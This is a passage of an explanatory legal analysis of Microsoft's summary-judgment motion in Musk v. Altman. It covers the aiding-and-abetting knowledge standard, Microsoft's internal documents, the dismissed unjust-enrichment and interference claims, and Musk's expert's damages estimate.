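# Microsoft's summary-judgment motion in Musk v. OpenAI

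## The lawsuit and Microsoft's place in it

*Musk v. Altman* (No. 4:24-cv-04722-YGR) is a civil case in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, in Oakland. Elon Musk helped found the AI developer OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and was one of its largest early donors. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they took his money on a promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and then used it to build a business. He later added Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into that business, alleging that it knowingly helped them break the promise.

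In October 2025 Microsoft asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, on the three claims it faced in the first phase of the case. On 15 January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers removed two of the claims and sent the third to trial. The third claim was that Microsoft aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally for someone else's benefit, which Musk says OpenAI owed its donors. That claim failed in May 2026, when an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge agreed, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

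### Musk's donations and the promise he alleges

Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the early history and also contains her ruling on Microsoft. Both sides accepted that the documents in it exist but disagreed about what they mean. Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever set up OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015 because they had concluded that someone other than Google should develop artificial general intelligence. OpenAI was to develop technology that would benefit the public, seek to release it as open source, and not be run for anyone's private gain.

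The judge put Musk's gifts at about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office space. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), by Musk's lawyers Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, lists transfers that add up to $44.56 million and separately mentions Tesla cars worth $248,295.

Musk's donations reached OpenAI through intermediaries, which became important later. He first gave to YC.org, which acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor until OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status. He later gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money and takes the tax deduction immediately, then advises the fund on which charity should receive it.

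By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for what they wanted to build. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. On 20 September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance. In November, however, Brockman wrote privately that if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's fraud claim relies heavily on that note.

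Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 but kept paying for the offices until 14 September 2020. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which capped investors' returns. It then moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Altman had sent Musk a draft term sheet in August 2018 and a draft announcement shortly before the launch, and Musk answered neither. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman told him how high the profit cap was or how much OpenAI had moved out of the nonprofit. Much of the later argument over whether Musk sued in time depends on how much he should have learned from those messages.

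### Microsoft's investments and the joint development agreement

In its first deal with OpenAI, in 2016, Microsoft supplied computing power at a discount in exchange for recognition as a sponsor. OpenAI had been running its research on Amazon's cloud, according to a Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire described. Musk preferred Microsoft and helped to arrange the change, according to a court exhibit that Windows Central quoted. At that time Microsoft was only a cloud supplier to a nonprofit. Its investments in OpenAI came after Musk had left the board.

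| Date | Microsoft's investment | Cap on its return | Cap as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion in OpenAI LP | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion in OpenAI LP | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion in OpenAI Global, LLC, which replaced OpenAI LP as the investment vehicle | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |
| Late 2024 | $750 million in the for-profit subsidiary | Not stated in the order | – |

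The four sums total $13.75 billion. The first three caps, before any annual increase, total $92 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft set the same figure as its target return in planning documents from early 2023. For OpenAI LP as a whole, returns had to pass a cap of more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the remainder. Musk calls that cap illusory. OpenAI had told the public that the subsidiary would put its mission ahead of returns to investors.

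When it invested in 2019, Microsoft signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement with both the nonprofit and OpenAI LP. Microsoft agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and became the exclusive cloud computing supplier to both entities. It received an exclusive licence to commercialise one of the models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source that model. The parties amended the agreement when Microsoft invested again in 2021 and 2023. Each time, Microsoft promised more supercomputing capacity and gained wider rights to the resulting intellectual property.

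This agreement is more awkward for Microsoft than the investments alone. Musk says he gave to OpenAI on two conditions, that it stay a nonprofit and that it be open source. Buying a stake in a subsidiary does not necessarily violate either condition. A contract that the nonprofit itself signed, and that kept a model closed for a year, is harder to reconcile with the open-source condition, and Musk's lawyers list exclusive licensing among the ways they say Microsoft assisted the breach. Microsoft could point to clauses in the investment contracts and the joint development agreement in which the OpenAI entities gave assurances that they were breaking no obligation to any third party.

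In September 2020, the month of his last payment, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He was responding to news that Microsoft had exclusively licensed the GPT-3 model. He first sued OpenAI more than three years later, in a California state court in February 2024, and then sued in federal court that August.

Microsoft's interest in OpenAI changed form as the motions were coming due. In September 2025, the two companies signed a non-binding memorandum that would let Microsoft convert its investments into shares in a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. OpenAI announced its restructuring in October and gave Microsoft a 27 percent stake, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) noted.

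### From the complaint to the ruling

Musk filed the federal suit alone on 5 August 2024, without naming Microsoft as a defendant. On 14 November 2024 he filed an amended complaint of twenty-six claims, adding Microsoft as a defendant and his AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff. The plaintiffs then asked the court to halt several of the defendants' business activities, including OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, until the case ended. Gonzalez Rogers refused in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) but offered a faster schedule for the core claims. In April 2025 she split the case into two phases and left the antitrust claims for the second.

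After a ruling on motions to dismiss, Musk filed the second amended complaint on 22 May 2025. His lawyers wrote that, apart from tidying and deletions, they had changed only the claims for breach of good faith and for racketeering. The three claims Microsoft attacked in October were therefore in substance those Musk had brought in November 2024. The evidence had changed by the autumn, because the parties had since exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath.

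On 9 October 2025 Musk had to choose between two overlapping theories against OpenAI, implied contract and unjust enrichment. He chose unjust enrichment, and later lost one of his claims against Microsoft as a result. OpenAI filed its motion for summary judgment on 17 October, and Microsoft filed a separate one the same month. Musk opposed both on 7 November. His lawyers argued that a reasonable jury could infer that Microsoft was aware of OpenAI's breach of duty to its donors, according to MLex's *Musk argues Microsoft, OpenAI can't avoid US suit over recapitalization* (2025).

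The judge heard argument on 7 January 2026. "This case is going to trial," she told the lawyers for Musk and OpenAI, as Swift (2026), in *Musk claims against OpenAI over for-profit conversion going to trial*, reported. Microsoft had a better afternoon. She had not yet decided whether to dismiss the unjust enrichment claim against it, according to The Republic. Her written order followed eight days later, with these results for Microsoft:

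- **Count IV, unjust enrichment** (keeping a benefit unfairly at another's expense): she granted Microsoft's motion, because Musk had no evidence of a quasi-contractual relationship with Microsoft and could seek the same relief as a remedy under Count XIX.
- **Count V, tortious interference with contract** (deliberately causing someone to break a contract with another person): she granted the motion, because Musk had given up the contract claim on which this one depended.
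- **Count XIX, aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty** (knowingly giving substantial help to another's breach): she denied the motion, because Musk had enough evidence, some of it from Microsoft's own files, for a jury to decide what Microsoft knew.

### What summary judgment decides

Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge grants summary judgment when there is no genuine dispute about any material fact, meaning one that could change the outcome, and the party asking for it is legally entitled to win. The judge does not weigh the evidence or decide which witnesses to believe. She reads all the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, who opposes the motion, and draws every justified inference in his favour.

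Because Musk would carry the burden of proof at trial, Microsoft could defeat a claim by pointing to one element for which he had no evidence, without having to show that it was innocent. On Count XIX, Microsoft challenged only one element, its own knowledge. Musk then had to produce enough evidence of that knowledge to create a triable issue, a factual dispute that only a trial can settle.

Surviving summary judgment is much easier than winning at trial. An ambiguous email can defeat a motion because the judge must read it in Musk's favor, though the same email might not persuade any juror. The dispute over timing shows the difference. Fraud claims have a three-year deadline, so Musk's would fail if he discovered the alleged fraud, or should have, before August 2021. OpenAI argued that he was too late because he had testified to suspecting a swindle in 2017 and had received the draft terms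 of OpenAI LP in 2018. Musk answered that he did not learn the true extent of the alleged fraud until 2023. Because the accounts conflicted, Gonzalez Rogers left the question for trial, and the case eventually failed on timing.

Toberoff gave the ruling a favorable reading when he told Bloomberg that it confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances by OpenAI's leaders. The judge found enough evidence for a jury to consider, but she did not find that anyone had lied or that Microsoft had helped.

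### Why OpenAI's defeat mattered to Microsoft

OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had sought summary judgment on all four first-phase claims against them: breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, fraud and unjust enrichment. Gonzalez Rogers denied their motion in full. The charitable trust claim mattered most for Microsoft. A charitable trust is property given for a charitable purpose, which the recipient must by law use for that purpose.

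OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk lacked standing, the right to bring the claim, because he had not made the cash donations himself, and the intermediaries owned the money by the time it reached OpenAI. The judge was not persuaded, because Musk had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She also thought a contrary rule would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

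OpenAI also argued that California law doesn't let a donor sue to enforce a charitable trust. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, an influential summary of the law that California's supreme court adopted in 1964, gave this argument some support because it excludes the settlor, the person who creates the trust, from those who can sue. The third edition includes the settlor, and the judge followed it because California courts now look to it for guidance. She added that Musk had a special interest in the trust, which would be enough by itself to let him sue.

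The remaining question was whether a trust existed. An outright gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one, and OpenAI said Musk had made only that kind of gift. Musk testified that he had attached his two conditions to the donations. Whether he had done so was a disputed fact, so the judge left it for trial.

Count XIX accuses Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of duty, so Microsoft could be liable only if OpenAI, Altman or Brockman had breached a duty to Musk. Musk argued that this duty arose from his donations, both through a trust he says they created and under a California statute on charitable fundraising. If OpenAI had shown that it owed him no such duty, the claim against Microsoft would have failed too, whatever Microsoft's executives knew. Without OpenAI's motion to rely on, Microsoft had to defeat Count XIX with its own argument that it had no actual knowledge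 of a breach.

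## The aiding-and-abetting claim and what Microsoft knew

In Count XIX, Musk alleged that Microsoft gave money and computing power to OpenAI's business while knowing that OpenAI's leaders were breaking their duty to its donors. Microsoft replied that it knew of no such duty. The two sides disputed what Microsoft's executives must have understood from the documents they read and wrote.

### The test from *Casey v. U.S. Bank*

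Gonzalez Rogers took her test for aiding and abetting from *Casey v. U.S. Bank National Ass'n* (2005), a California appeal about bank fraud. Justice Ikola wrote that a person is liable if he knows that someone else's conduct is a breach of duty and gives that person substantial assistance or encouragement. The helper must have actual knowledge of the specific wrong he is helping with.

That appeal shows how demanding the rule can be. A bankruptcy trustee sued three banks after officers of an investment company, DFJ Italia, allegedly stole more than $36 million from it. He alleged that the banks paid obviously forged cheques, let the officers carry out cash in unmarked duffel bags, often more than $250,000 at a time, and knew the officers were laundering money. Ikola held that this was not enough, because the breach of duty was the theft from DFJ and the trustee had not alleged that the banks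 knew the money was DFJ's. The court let the trustee amend his complaint.

Ikola relied on two federal cases with opposite results. In *Sharp*, a lender allegedly knew that a company's managers were inflating its sales figures, but not that they were also diverting $44 million of its money. The court dismissed the claim because "suspicion and surmise do not constitute actual knowledge". The claim survived in *Neilson*, where investors alleged that banks knew an adviser was running a Ponzi scheme and departed from their usual procedures to accommodate him.

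The banks had also argued that routine services to a customer could never count as substantial assistance. Ikola disagreed, reasoning that even an ordinary transaction can qualify if the bank actually knows it is helping the customer commit a particular wrong. That may be why Microsoft contested only knowledge. It had supplied billions of dollars and built supercomputers for OpenAI, so it could not easily have called its help insubstantial.

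Microsoft also argued that it could not have intended to assist a breach it knew nothing about. Gonzalez Rogers answered in a footnote to her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that aiding and abetting has no separate intent requirement, and that the helper only has to intend the actions that provide the help. California cases are less clear on this than her footnote suggests. Ikola quoted one decision requiring "a conscious decision to participate in tortious activity" and another requiring an intent to facilitate the wrong. The difference did not affect the motion, because Microsoft's only reason for denying intent was its lack of knowledge. It could matter to an investor that knew of a breach and went ahead purely for its own commercial reasons.

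### Microsoft's case that it did not know

Microsoft first argued that months of depositions had produced no testimony that anyone at Microsoft had been told of a duty to Musk. The two conditions Musk says he attached to his gifts would have come out of dealings between him and OpenAI's other founders, in which Microsoft took no part.

OpenAI's 2016 application to the tax authorities for charitable status also disclosed no agreement with Musk. The omission helped Microsoft because an outsider who read the application would have found no sign of a special obligation, and because it is some evidence that OpenAI and Musk had no such agreement.

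Microsoft had also obtained assurances from OpenAI each time it made a major investment:

- In July 2019 the nonprofit and OpenAI LP represented, in both the investment agreement and the joint development agreement, that they had legal authority to sign and that the deal would put them in breach of no obligation to a third party.
- In March 2021 they repeated both assurances in the new investment agreement and the amended joint development agreement.
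- In January 2023 the second amendment to the joint development agreement contained a further assurance that OpenAI's performance would violate no obligation to a third party.

Microsoft asked whether the deal would wrong anyone else and got a written answer from the charity, so it can reasonably argue that it believed the answer. It kept this position through the trial. Its lawyer Russell Cohen told The American Lawyer (2026) that he had presented Microsoft as "a responsible partner" that knew of no conditions on the donations and became involved only after Musk had abandoned OpenAI. Microsoft did invest only after Musk left, but it had been selling OpenAI discounted computing since 2016.

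Microsoft seems to have had less reason for suspicion than the banks in *Casey*. It had seen no forged cheques or bags of cash, and it was investing in a subsidiary that OpenAI had publicly announced, under contracts that the nonprofit had signed.

### Musk's evidence from Microsoft's files

Musk relied on emails, notes and presentations written over six years, and asked the court to infer from them that Microsoft knew. He had no document in which a Microsoft executive acknowledged a duty to donors. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, cautioned that Musk's side had selected the exhibits to support his claims.

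In August 2016, when Microsoft was trying to win OpenAI's business from Amazon, its staff prepared a presentation called "OpenAI on Azure Big Compute". It described OpenAI as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and listed Musk as a founder and co-chair. Nadella had known of the nonprofit from the start, having sent colleagues its introductory blog post the day after its founding. GeekWire reported that, in the same period, he wondered how OpenAI could stay truly "open" if it was tied to Amazon's cloud alone.

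The deck is good evidence that Microsoft knew what OpenAI was for and that Musk was important to it, but weak evidence of what Microsoft knew about his donations. A founder and co-chair is not necessarily a donor, and Gonzalez Rogers cited a separate item as evidence that Microsoft knew Musk was a major one. The staff who wrote the deck described the mission that OpenAI advertised to everyone and did not mention any condition on a gift.

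A few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI planned a commercial venture to sell AI training hardware and related services. Nadella circulated the plan, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied in a March 2018 email, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He added that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort to gather machine-learning talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

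This was Musk's best document. Sixteen months before Microsoft's first investment, Scott had identified the same two departures that Musk later sued over, from open to closed and from nonprofit to for-profit, and had connected both to the donors. But his wording suggests he was guessing. He wondered what the donors knew and inferred from their ideology what they must have wanted. He did not mention Musk, a promise or a legal obligation, and he was reacting to a hardware business rather than the capped-profit company in which Microsoft eventually invested. The judge's account does not indicate that anyone answered his question.

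In October 2020, a month after Musk complained publicly about Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning". The meeting notes break off there, and Gonzalez Rogers presumed that the missing word was OpenAI. Nadella commented that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

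This evidence identifies Musk and his grievance, and shows the chief executive taking it seriously five months before Microsoft invested another $2 billion. But a company can worry about a famous critic without believing that he has a legal claim. GeekWire described the executives as discussing a perception that Microsoft effectively owned OpenAI, which suggests the meeting was about reputation. The fragment about getting caught up in something could equally refer to a legal problem, bad publicity or attention from regulators.

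In February 2022, Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to change OpenAI's structure as it became more commercial. One objective was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". In tax law, private benefit means that a charity serves private interests instead of the public.

This document comes closest to the conversion at the centre of Musk's suit, and Microsoft had it about a year before committing $10 billion. A Microsoft lawyer who read it would have understood that someone at OpenAI saw a tension between the charity's control and the business's profits. But that tension concerned OpenAI's obligations as a tax-exempt body, which differ from a promise to a particular donor. Trying to reduce a legal risk is also consistent with wanting to obey the law.

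A July 2019 message in the court file also supports Musk, although Gonzalez Rogers did not list it in her ruling on knowledge. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to Nadella, Scott and others about OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. She said the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to GeekWire. Her scepticism fits Musk's argument that the cap was illusory. But she added that the cap was Altman's decision, and her doubts about it do not show that she knew it betrayed anyone.

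Microsoft also had an effective veto over "Major Decisions" at OpenAI LP, including changes to its structure, because it had contributed 85 percent of the partners' money. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that this veto covered the conversion into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft therefore could not claim to be a distant shareholder that learned of the restructuring from the news, but a right to approve a change is not evidence of knowing that the change is wrongful.

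### Why the judge sent the claim to trial

Gonzalez Rogers began with the rule that a plaintiff can prove actual knowledge by inference. Defendants seldom write down that they are helping to commit a wrong, so requiring a confession would protect those who were careful. She relied on her own earlier decision in *Angioscore, Inc. v. Trireme Medical, Inc. et al* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2014), which held that circumstantial evidence is enough but a vague suspicion of wrongdoing is not. She also relied on *Martinez v. Bank of America* (Kitching, 2000) for the principle that the evidence may show that a defendant "must have known" the relevant facts.

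She then listed Scott's email, the October 2020 notes, and the evidence that Microsoft's executives knew of the nonprofit mission, Musk's donations and the goal of removing the nonprofit from control. She held that together these raised a triable issue as to whether Microsoft had actual knowledge "beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing".

The judge accepted that the witnesses' silence, the tax application and the contractual assurances all counted against Musk. But she said this evidence "only contradicts Musk's articulation", and it did not negate his documents. A jury could believe that OpenAI gave Microsoft written assurances and that Microsoft's executives knew otherwise, so the question had to go to trial.

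Gonzalez Rogers also described the duty more broadly than Microsoft had. Microsoft argued that it knew of no breach of duties owed to Musk, but she found a dispute over whether it knew of a breach of duties owed to OpenAI's donors, including Musk. Scott's email helps Musk much more under her version, because Scott was writing about the big donors as a group. Under Microsoft's version, Musk would also have had to connect the email to himself.

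### Whether knowing the mission means knowing of a breach

Microsoft clearly knew that OpenAI was a charity with donors, and it knew in detail how OpenAI was becoming a business because it was paying for much of the change. Neither fact is a breach of duty on its own, since charities may own businesses and donors often give without conditions. On Musk's theory, the change became wrongful only because of the terms on which he gave, and little of the evidence of Microsoft's knowledge concerns those terms. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss this gap at length in her order.

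A critic of the ruling could therefore say that Musk had the same problem as the trustee in *Casey*. The banks there allegedly knew almost everything about the officers' conduct except whose money it was, and the claim failed because they lacked that knowledge. Here, the question is whether Microsoft knew that the money came with conditions. Scott suspected that it did, but Ikola treated suspicion as insufficient even when a bank had far more alarming things to suspect.

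Hinshaw's *Non-Fiduciary Held Liable for Aiding and Abetting Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, a law firm's note on another California case, describes a successful claim in which the plaintiff proved that the defendants actually knew of the fiduciary duties owed to it. Musk's claim also looks weaker by comparison, because he could point to no equally direct evidence of what Microsoft knew.

The two cases that Gonzalez Rogers cited for proving knowledge by inference do not solve this problem either. In *AngioScore*, a director of a medical device company had secretly developed a rival product through other companies he had founded. He helped run those companies, and the law attributes an officer's knowledge to the company, so his knowledge of his breach counted as theirs. Altman and Brockman were not officers of Microsoft, so Musk had to prove knowledge through people such as Nadella and Scott, who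 had no part in the original promises.

*Martinez* is a less similar case. A bank had bought a house at a foreclosure sale, and before it could evict the former owners, their dogs killed a neighbour's child. The court had to decide whether the bank owed the child's family a duty of care, which depended partly on whether it knew the dogs were dangerous. Kitching upheld summary judgment for the bank because a manager had sworn that she knew of no earlier attack and the family had produced nothing to contradict her. Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged in her citation that the case was about a duty of care.

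The phrase she borrowed from it is still sound, as long as nobody confuses "must have known" with "should have known". A landlord who heard a tenant's dog attack visitors every week must have known that it was vicious, while one who never visited perhaps should have known but did not. In an opinion published by the California Courts on another dog attack, the appeal court upheld a trial judge's decision to set aside a jury's verdict against the landlords because no substantial evidence showed that they knew of the danger.

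This criticism has good answers. Ikola explained that he applied the knowledge requirement strictly because the defendants before him were banks, which process transactions quickly, owe their customers privacy and have no general duty to police accounts to protect strangers. Microsoft, by contrast, spent months negotiating each deal, received OpenAI's restructuring plans from Altman himself and had senior executives discussing what the plans meant. The trustee's claim also failed because he never alleged the crucial fact, while Musk alleged it and had documents from which a jury might infer it.

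Another answer comes from Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on OpenAI's motion, where she held that a donor can create a trust by giving for a specific purpose that matches what the charity already does, as when someone gives a research hospital money for medical research. If the terms of Musk's trust required only that OpenAI remain the open nonprofit it claimed to be, then Microsoft's knowledge of the mission brought it much closer to knowing those terms. She did not make this connection in her ruling on Microsoft, but it is probably the best defence of the result.

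Musk's own account of what he knew creates a different difficulty. To show that he had sued in time, he said he discovered the full wrongdoing in 2023. Yet his claim against Microsoft required it to have known of the breach while it was investing, from 2019 onwards. The two positions can both be true, because Musk said he did not know how far OpenAI had departed from what he had asked for, and Microsoft, which knew about the deals, said it did not know what he had asked for. But a jury would have to believe that Microsoft learned what Musk had asked for before Musk learned the extent of OpenAI's departure from it.

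The dates might also make knowledge easier to prove for some investments than for others. Musk's evidence from before the first $1 billion investment included the slide deck, Scott's email and evidence of what Microsoft knew about the mission and the donors. The meeting notes came before the 2021 investment, and the restructuring plan before the one in 2023. Musk contended that all of Microsoft's investments had assisted the breach. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, March 2026), Gonzalez Rogers left the jury to decide which of them, if any, had caused the harm.

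## The other claims against Microsoft

Microsoft defeated Counts IV and V without having to resolve what its executives knew, but losing those counts hurt Musk less than it might seem.

### Tortious interference with contract

To win on Count V, Musk had to prove that he had a valid contract with OpenAI, that Microsoft knew about it and acted intentionally to cause a breach, and that a breach followed and harmed him. The contract was always the weak part of the claim. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers rejected Musk's argument that emails from 2015 to 2019 formed an express contract, meaning one stated in words, but let him proceed on an implied-in-fact contract, which a court infers from the parties' conduct.

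For that reason, she let Count V proceed against Microsoft in May 2025, when she was testing only whether Musk's allegations, if true, would support a claim. She dismissed the same count against OpenAI's for-profit subsidiaries because she treated them as OpenAI's agents, and in California an agent cannot be liable for interfering with its principal's contract. Microsoft was an outsider and did not have that protection.

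That October, Musk chose to pursue unjust enrichment instead of the implied contract claim, which left no contract for Microsoft to have interfered with. Microsoft made this point in a footnote, and Musk's side conceded it at the January hearing. Gonzalez Rogers granted the motion on the interference claim in a short paragraph, so she did not decide whether Microsoft knew of a contract or had encouraged OpenAI to break it.

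The choice was probably sensible. Against OpenAI, unjust enrichment spared Musk from proving that a few friendly emails had created a contract, and it let him seek what OpenAI had gained, which was far more than he had given. The claim he gave up against Microsoft would have been hard to prove anyway, because he would have had to show that Microsoft knew of an unwritten contract between him and OpenAI.

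Two other kinds of claim against Microsoft had already failed by then. Musk had accused it of aiding and abetting fraud, but he alleged false promises made from 2015 to early 2019, and Gonzalez Rogers found that Microsoft did nothing that could have helped the move to a for-profit until July 2019. Musk also alleged that Microsoft learned of the promises later, while investigating OpenAI before investing. She answered that learning of a promise is different from knowing that whoever made it was lying. The claim for aiding a breach of duty avoided the timing problem because Musk said the breach was still going on when Microsoft invested.

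Musk's other accusation against Microsoft was racketeering. The judge dismissed it in May 2025 because developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not racketeering acts, but she let him try again. Microsoft and OpenAI replied that his new complaint added no facts showing a pattern of fraud, according to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI file replies in support of dismissing Musk's US case* (2025). She dismissed the claims for good that August, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

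### Unjust enrichment

Federal courts applying California law treat a standalone unjust enrichment claim as a quasi-contract claim. The court acts as if the two sides had a contract so that it can order one of them to return a benefit. For example, a court can make someone who receives a bank transfer meant for a neighbour pay it back, even though that person promised nothing.

Musk's unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft had always largely overlapped with his other claims. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers let it continue because it relied on the same conduct as the surviving contract-interference and aiding-and-abetting claims. By January 2026 the interference claim was gone. At the hearing, Musk's side conceded that the unjust enrichment claim relied on the same evidence as the aiding-and-abetting claim and sought the same relief.

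Microsoft mainly argued that this made the claim a duplicate. Musk replied that the two claims had different elements, so he could pursue both. Microsoft also argued that it could not have kept its profits unjustly if it knew of no wrong. Musk answered that constructive knowledge, meaning what Microsoft should have known, was enough. The judge rejected Microsoft's argument because a jury might find that Microsoft actually knew of a wrong, and she did not say whether constructive knowledge was enough.

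The judge ruled for Microsoft because Musk had not shown that it "obtained any benefit directly" from him. Swift reported that she had also said at the hearing that there was no evidence Microsoft had received a benefit from Musk. She relied on *Roadrunner Intermodal Services v. T.G.S. Transportation* (2021), in which a federal court in California granted summary judgment against a plaintiff that had not given the defendant any benefit at its own expense. Musk also had no contract-like relationship with Microsoft, and apart from the aiding-and-abetting allegations, he had no facts to show that Microsoft's gains were unjust.

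OpenAI was in a different position because it had received about $38 million from Musk. It argued that he could not sue for fraud and also seek restitution for the same conduct. Gonzalez Rogers let both claims go to trial because the unjust enrichment claim concerned an implied agreement, while the fraud claim concerned what Altman and Brockman had told him. OpenAI also argued that Musk had never expected to be paid for his gifts. She replied in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the requirement to expect payment applies to people who provide services, which was not the basis of his claim.

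Musk could have argued that Microsoft benefited indirectly from his gifts. His donations helped pay for OpenAI's early work, OpenAI moved the resulting intellectual property into its subsidiary, and Microsoft bought rights in what the subsidiary produced. The judge had not treated intermediaries as an obstacle when she held that Musk could sue over money he gave through donor-advised funds. But those funds passed his money to OpenAI on his advice, whereas OpenAI made its own deals with Microsoft, which paid billions of dollars for what it got.

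### Microsoft's profits as a remedy

Musk could still seek Microsoft's profits after losing Count IV, because unjust enrichment can also be a remedy for another wrong. Gonzalez Rogers cited *Stapleton v. JPMorgan Chase Bank* (2025), in which a federal court dismissed an unjust enrichment claim that merely repeated the plaintiff's aiding-and-abetting allegations, but left the plaintiff free to seek the same relief if those allegations succeeded. She also cited *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), in which a California appeal court held that someone who aids a breach of fiduciary duty may have to give up the profits, a remedy called disgorgement. The amount can greatly exceed what the victim lost.

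The ruling took away Musk's second way to reach those profits. If a jury had decided that Microsoft should have known about OpenAI's breach but did not actually know, Count XIX would have failed, and Musk would have had no separate claim on which to argue that constructive knowledge was enough. The quasi-contract claim was not promising, though. Besides the missing benefit, it had a two-year deadline, a year shorter than the one for fraud, and Musk did not sue Microsoft until November 2024.

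Making disgorgement a remedy also left more of the decision to the judge. Before the trial, the parties agreed to address liability first and remedies second, with the jury only advising Gonzalez Rogers on remedies, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026). She had also not answered Microsoft's argument that Musk could not have this relief on Count IV because ordinary damages would be adequate. Microsoft might have tried a similar argument against disgorgement if it had lost on liability.

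### How Musk arrived at $134 billion

The day after the ruling, Musk filed a request for between $79 billion and $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). *The Trial of the Century* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, gives the exact ranges for each company.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sought from OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
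| Sought from Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Total | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

Microsoft's share was between 17 and 19 percent of the total amount Musk sought. Even the low estimate of that share was almost as much as the $13.75 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Musk also planned to ask for punitive damages and perhaps an injunction.

The high total is more than 3,500 times what Musk gave. He defended the amount by comparing himself to an early startup investor, who may earn many times the original stake, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Seeks up to $134 Billion From OpenAI And Microsoft* (2026). The comparison is awkward because his case is that he gave to a charity, and donors aren't supposed to get a return. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk later asked for any money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, which removes much of the awkwardness.

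The figures came from C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist whom Musk hired as an expert witness. His central estimate was that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk. He based it on four things:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018, which Musk put at about 60 percent of its seed funding
- the stake that the founders pencilled in for Musk in 2017, when they drew up a table of who might own a for-profit OpenAI
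- Musk's current stake in xAI
- his help other than money, such as recruiting staff and making introductions

These are weak grounds for so large a share. The 2017 table describes a company that the founders never set up, and Musk's stake in xAI is in a different business. His share of the early donations is more relevant, but it reflects little of the work and the billions of dollars that went into OpenAI after he left. ChatGPT came out more than four years after he resigned. Wazzan acknowledged that his calculation was not something one would find "in a textbook", according to *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI*.

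To estimate Microsoft's gains, Wazzan assumed that part of its stake in the for-profit company should go back to the nonprofit. He set that part equal to the nonprofit's own stake in the company, then attributed 50 to 75 percent of the result to Musk. If the low estimate uses 50 percent and the high one 75 percent, he must have started with $26.6 billion to $33.4 billion of Microsoft's gains. Engadget's *Elon Musk is looking for a $134 billion payout from OpenAI* reported that Musk's filing used a $500 billion valuation of OpenAI, which would make Microsoft's 27 percent stake worth $135 billion. Wazzan therefore seems to have treated about a fifth to a quarter of that stake as belonging to the nonprofit.

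Microsoft objected that this step counted the nonprofit's value twice, because Musk was already claiming a share of the nonprofit's stake from OpenAI and would then claim more from Microsoft by assuming that the nonprofit should also have owned some of Microsoft's stake.

### The ruling on Wazzan's evidence

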